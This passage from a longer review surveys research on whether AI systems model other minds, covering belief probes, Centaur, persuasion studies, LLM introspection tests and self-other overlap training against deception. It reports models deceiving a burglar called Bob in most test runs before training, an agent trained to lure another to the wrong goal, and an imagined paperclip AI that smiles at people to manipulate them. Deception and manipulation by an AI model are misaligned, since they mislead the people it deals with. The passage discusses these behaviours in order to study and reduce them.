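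The model needs a further step when one character can watch another. If Carla can't see what Bob is doing, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what she believes is in the bottle. The researchers took the activations for the sentence about who could see whom and replaced them with activations from a story in which Carla could see Bob. The model's answer then changed to the drink.

Prakash and colleagues found similar mechanisms in two other models and in a second set of stories. This is strong evidence that such models can keep track of who saw what, and that their answers depend on it. But the mechanism is a general way to store which things go together. A model could use the same labels to remember which child owns which bicycle, and Prakash and colleagues think the mechanism is important for reasoning about all kinds of text. The experiments also used only stories that the model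 already answered correctly, so they don't explain failures like those with the transparent bag.

A model can correctly represent what someone believes and still not use it to predict what they will do. *SimpleToM*, which Yuling Gu and colleagues published in 2024, includes a story about Mary, who takes a can of crisps to the till in a supermarket. The crisps inside are mouldy. The models of the time usually answered correctly that Mary didn't know about the mould, but when asked what she would do next, they often predicted that she would report it instead of paying.

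Predicting others' behavior is different from acting well on those predictions. Researchers call this difference the literal–functional gap, a term that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. Mary's case suggests there can be an earlier gap, between knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do. Prakash and colleagues traced how models answer questions, while Slater and colleagues observed actions without looking inside the models. Neither experiment shows whether a belief represented in this way guides the model's actions.

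### Knowing people or knowing a person

The characters in these tests have no personalities, so a model can answer correctly by predicting what anyone in their position would believe. Real people do have personalities, but a model can still score well at predicting their choices without using any information about the individual. Suppose that 70 people out of 100 always take the safe option and 30 always gamble. A model that predicts "safe" for everyone will be right 70% of the time, while one that is given a single past choice from each person can be right every time.

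In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices. They fine-tuned a Llama model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't trained on better than existing psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure.

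Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but doubt that it works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues showed that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give the same response. A person who understood the order would have expected everyone to follow it, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions.

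Before each prediction, Centaur receives the choices that the same person has made so far in the experiment, so it could form a temporary model of her, as ToMnet does of an agent. But it could also predict well just by using people's general tendency to repeat their choices. When Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate whole sequences of choices without any human choices as input, its behaviour diverged from people's. Researchers could test how much Centaur learns about a person by giving it someone else's earlier choices and measuring how much worse its predictions become. If its accuracy hardly changed, it would be relying on what people in general do.

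Persuasion raises the same question. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Skilled persuaders are often good at reading their audience, so people might naturally credit the systems with the same ability.

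However, a speaker who presents plenty of relevant facts clearly may persuade many different listeners without adapting to any of them. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) gives some support to this explanation. Across nearly 77,000 people, the most persuasive AI systems packed their messages with factual claims, though these were often less accurate. Tailoring messages to information about the listener added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion.

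Even without a profile, the systems could adapt to the individual by answering whatever objection the listener had just raised. To measure how much that matters, researchers could show some people a conversation that the system had with someone else who started from the same opinion. If it persuaded them almost as well as having their own conversation did, the system's success would depend little on a model of the person it was talking to.

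## Do AI systems model people by consulting themselves?

People often predict others by starting from themselves, partly because they know their own minds best. An AI system may have no such starting point. ToMnet learned to predict blind agents and agents without memory by watching them, but it never moved around the grid itself, so it had no behaviour of its own to compare with theirs.

### Prediction without empathy

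In *Sympathetic Minds* (Read the Sequences), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI could predict people without using itself as a model. By "empathy" he means using one's own brain as a hypothesis about another brain. With "sympathy," a person also smiles when another person smiles and hurts when that person hurts. He guesses that sympathy began among relatives, since a mother who winced at her child's pain would help the child in many situations. Brains already copied other people's states to predict them, so sympathy would have required only a small evolutionary change.

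People can't use their visual cortex for hearing in the dark, but a program can move computing power from one job to another. An AI could therefore run a separate model of a person, perhaps on different principles from its own, and keep it apart from its own beliefs and goals. The person would be "a hypothesis like any other hypothesis, just a little bigger". Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might smile at people because it predicts that this will make them more helpful, but feel nothing when they smile back.

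The argument depends on the AI having the capacity for a second model. An AI and the people it predicts will both know a great deal about rain, money and sandwiches, and it would be more efficient for the AI to reuse its own knowledge than to store it again for each person. The AI would then be partly consulting itself, as Nichols does when he assumes that Stich also knows who the vice president is.

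It also assumes that the AI can find a good model of a person without already having one. Yudkowsky thinks humans couldn't do this in a lifetime, so the AI would need more data or a better way to search possible explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that data about behaviour wouldn't be enough without some assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong.

Yudkowsky claims only that an AI *could* model people without empathy, so one system that models people by consulting itself would not refute him. His claim would be less plausible if researchers kept finding that capable systems predict people with the same processes that produce their own choices, and do worse with people who choose differently from them, even with plenty of data and computing power.

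### An assistant made from descriptions of people

LLMs fit neither picture neatly. According to the persona argument, an LLM learns to predict many kinds of people before post-training makes one character, the assistant, much more likely than the rest. Until then, it has no settled character of its own to consult. A person who simulates others uses herself to understand them, whereas developers build the assistant from what the model has already learned about other people. This is closer to Carruthers's view that self-knowledge depends on the ability to read other minds.

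An LLM also doesn't set aside a separate program for each person, as Yudkowsky's AI would. The same network writes the assistant's replies and predicts what Alice will do, but that doesn't mean it predicts Alice by consulting itself. An actor who has played both Hamlet and Claudius used the same memory and voice for both, yet he can work out what Claudius would do without asking what Hamlet would do.

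Post-training could still make an LLM more self-centred. It repeatedly rewards the assistant's habits of answering, and some of these habits may spread to the model's predictions about everyone else.

### Can a model predict itself?

If an LLM uses itself as a template, it needs a way to work out what it would do. Researchers have mostly treated this as a question of introspection. People seem to have privileged access to some of their own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to look for signs of it.

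*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) tested whether LLMs have something similar. The researchers asked models how they would answer hypothetical prompts. For instance, if someone asked the model to complete "Near the summits of Mount", what would be the second letter of its response? A model that would answer "Fuji" should say "u". The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model were relying only on those examples, it should have had no consistent advantage over the second in predicting its own behaviour on new kinds of question.

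| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better, so a difference in overall capability can't explain the result. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by further fine-tuning it on a different model's answers, without giving it any information about the change. Its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

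Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, so that a model works out internally that it would answer "Fuji", then reads off the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a model can't compose a whole story internally before producing its first word. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they themselves would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

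Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model will predict itself better than it predicts others simply because no other model is as similar to it. They therefore compared models with very similar ones, such as versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They measured which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. Across 21 open models, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. Even within one model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

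These models weren't trained to predict their own behavior, unlike those of Binder and colleagues, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the second result is a good reason to doubt that Binder and colleagues' result shows privileged access. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, and Binder and colleagues had no very similar model to compare with either one.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked four models about their temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects their choice of words. The models wrote a factual, ordinary or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no more accurate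 than other models that read the same sentence. Song and colleagues compare a correct answer reached this way to a patient reading a thermometer and reporting a fever. The test was hard, however, because temperature acts on the probabilities after the network has calculated them, so the network has no direct record of the setting.

Newer tests also have mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. The other models were from different families, so this advantage, too, could come from similarity.

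*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a sensible way to reconcile some of these findings. It accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models, and attributes this to each model having its own set of learned concepts. According to the paper, this advantage does not require a model to be aware of how it is processing a question.

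Using oneself as a template doesn't require that awareness either, since the observer who simulates Frank may have no idea how her own decision-making works. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) treats self-simulation as an alternative to real introspection, but self-simulation is exactly the ability a simulator needs. The evidence that LLMs are poor at introspection is therefore only weak evidence that they don't model people by simulation. The experiments of Binder and colleagues suggest that some models can, after training, use an answer they haven't given, but they don't show that a model ever uses such an answer to predict a person.

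### What Noor thinks is in the jug

A model that consults itself also has to keep its own view separate from the other person's. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for this separation inside Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers gave the model the story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and trained probes on its activations to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

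They placed the probes on attention heads, the parts of an LLM that carry information from one word to another. Many heads carried information about what was true. Most heads revealed nothing about Noor's belief, but probes on a group in the middle layers identified it with more than 80% accuracy. Some heads in this group carried both kinds of information. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) later found many such heads in models that also process images.

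The paper's title describes the two representations as beliefs of "self and others", but the "self" here is someone who knows everything in the story. The assistant isn't a character in the story, and its events don't affect the assistant. Readers of a novel also keep the facts of the plot apart from what the heroine believes, and they can do so without thinking about themselves. The probes therefore show that the model separates fact from belief, but not that it separates itself from others.

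Mistral often failed to use this separation. It answered 95% of questions correctly when the character's belief was true, but only 33% when it was false, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. It usually answered as if Noor had the same information it did.

This looks like the curse of knowledge, with the model having the information about Noor's belief but its knowledge of the facts overriding it. The results of altering the model's activations fit that reading. Pushing them towards "Noor believes this" had almost no effect. Pushing them away from "this is true" raised the score on false beliefs from 33% to 49%. Pushing them towards "Noor believes this and it is false" raised it to 66%, but lowered the score on true beliefs from 95% to 85%.

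Still, the facts were in the text the model had just read. As with the washed-out bridge, a text predictor may have learned to give such details extra weight regardless of who knows them. A clearer case of projection would involve something the model learned in training. Researchers could ask it how many people in a town know various facts, such as the capital of Kazakhstan, and check whether it overestimates the number more for facts it can recall than for equally obscure facts it can't.

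Larger models did much better even then. GPT-4 scored 98% on the false beliefs that Mistral got wrong. But when it had to infer a character's belief from her actions, it scored 86% for true beliefs and only 53% for false ones.

### Expecting people to be too rational

An assistant that reasons carefully might also expect people to reason more carefully than they do. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 9,831 choices people had already made between gambles. It judged rationality by expected value, the average payout if someone took a gamble many times. A 50% chance of $10 has an expected value of $5, so by this standard everyone should prefer it to a certain $4, though many people would take the $4.

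| | Correlation with the option of higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices | 0.48 | |
| GPT-4o's predictions, answering at once | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's predictions, reasoning step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 70B's predictions, reasoning step by step | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B's predictions, reasoning step by step | 0.57 | 0.46 |

When GPT-4o reasoned first, its predictions of people's choices followed expected value almost perfectly, unlike their actual choices. When researchers asked it to stand in for a participant and choose for itself, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value. Its predictions about people were therefore closer to its own choices than to theirs, as we would expect if it was projecting.

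But the resemblance may have a simpler cause. A model that writes out its reasoning about a gamble will probably calculate the expected value, because textbooks discuss gambles that way, and the result is then in its context whoever the question is about. When GPT-4o did not write out its reasoning, its predictions tracked expected value less closely than people's choices did.

Liu and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Authors and editors remove many mistakes before publication, so the training text may make people look more rational than they are. The models may also have learned the mistake from people, who tend to assume that others choose rationally. In a second task, GPT-4o saw which set of objects someone had chosen and inferred what she liked, and its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants. If the model learned the mistake from people, its error is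 little evidence of whether it consults itself.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what *monkeys* would choose, its answers became less rational and closer to what people had actually chosen, so it evidently wasn't just copying its own choice every time. It could have started from that choice and corrected it for monkeys, or applied an assumption that monkeys are bad at gambling.

Changes in the models' own choices offer another way to look for projection. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave leading LLMs a large set of experiments that psychologists and economists had designed for people. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers to tasks about preferences became more human-like, but the advanced, large models often gave rational answers to tasks about beliefs. If LLMs project, their predictions about people should have improved in the preference tasks and become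 too rational in the belief tasks.

A better test would copy the logic of *Deciding to simulate*. Buchanan and Foster showed that fine-tuning can give a model a chosen attitude to risk, so researchers could make an assistant bolder, then ask it to predict ordinary people's gambles. If it then predicted bolder choices than before, it might be projecting. They would also have to fine-tune another copy to predict a bold stranger's choices, and check whether that copy made bolder choices itself. If it did, the training had probably changed how the network handles gambles, whoever is choosing.

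### Training a model to treat others as itself

Some researchers want AI systems to rely on similarities between themselves and others, whether or not the systems already do. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model has to represent others differently from itself to deceive them, so they trained models to represent the two more similarly.

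In the main test, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap item and the other an expensive one. Both the model and Bob want to steal the expensive item. Bob asks which room to go to, and sending him to the cheap item counts as deception. For training, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one, *you* want to steal an item and have to suggest a room to *yourself*. In the other, *Bob* wants to steal it and you have to suggest a room to *Bob*.

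The researchers ran two prompts through the model, one with "you" and one with "Bob", and compared the activations at one layer by averaging the squared differences between them. If each prompt produced only two activations, 1 and 3 for "you" and 2 and 1 for "Bob", the differences would be 1 and 2, and the average of their squares would be 2.5. Training adjusted the model to reduce this average. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

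| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar story, before training | 73.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar story, with an instruction to be honest to Bob | 73.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar story, after training | 17.3 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Escape from a locked room, before and after | 98.8, 59.2 | 98.8, 6.6 | 100, 0.5 |
| Treasure hunt, before and after | 100, 99.7 | 100, 0 | 99.6, 0 |

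Deceptive answers fell sharply in the burglar story, and the models' scores on a general ability test changed little. The last two rows matter more because the training prompts didn't cover those stories. The two larger models gave honest answers in both, but Mistral still deceived Bob in nearly every treasure hunt.

One objection is that the training may have taught the models an answer rather than changed how they represent Bob. Someone deciding which room to steal an item from will choose the room where it is. If training makes the model process a question about Bob like a question about its own choice, it will name that room too. Carauleanu and colleagues compared their method with an instruction to be honest, but a stricter comparison would be ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers to the same prompts. Another useful test would be to make the activations for Bob more like those for a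 third burglar instead. If deception fell just as much, similarity to the self would not be the reason.

The measure can also fall without the two patterns becoming more alike in shape. If all the activations in the example shrank by half, the average would drop from 2.5 to 0.625. In Gemma, the average difference across one main type of layer didn't change, and the researchers found a reduction only when they looked at the attention layers.

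They also tried the method on a simple agent that had information about which of two landmarks was the goal and could lure a colour-blind agent to the wrong one. They measured overlap by how little the first agent's activations changed when the second came into view. Agents trained to deceive had less overlap than honest ones, and the difference was reliable enough to tell them apart. But the honest agent earned its reward by going straight to the goal, so it didn't need to track the agent following it. An agent that ignored all others would have perfect overlap by this measure, so high overlap doesn't by itself show empathy.

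Carauleanu and colleagues took the idea from brain research. They cite findings that people who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more overlap than others in the anterior insula, and that people with psychopathic traits show less overlap when they respond to pain. These are correlations, and overlapping brain activity can have causes other than using oneself as a model. When people who had never felt pain saw others hurt, their insula still became active. The human studies also compare what a person feels with what she sees happen to someone else, whereas the model only processed two sentences about burglary, and the "you" in one of them was a character in a story. The analogy is a reasonable source for the idea, but evidence that the method works has to come from the models' answers.

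Greater overlap could also make a model worse at understanding people. A model that treats others as itself may attribute its own knowledge to them, as Mistral did with Noor. An assistant might, for example, respond as if the user could see a file that only the assistant has read. Carauleanu and colleagues tested for this mistake with a scenario in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is. After training, Mistral and Gemma answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time. But the scenario was probably too easy to show whether training had made the mistake more common. Mistral also had a perfect score before training, while a Mistral model of the same size failed two-thirds of the false-belief questions set by Zhu and colleagues.
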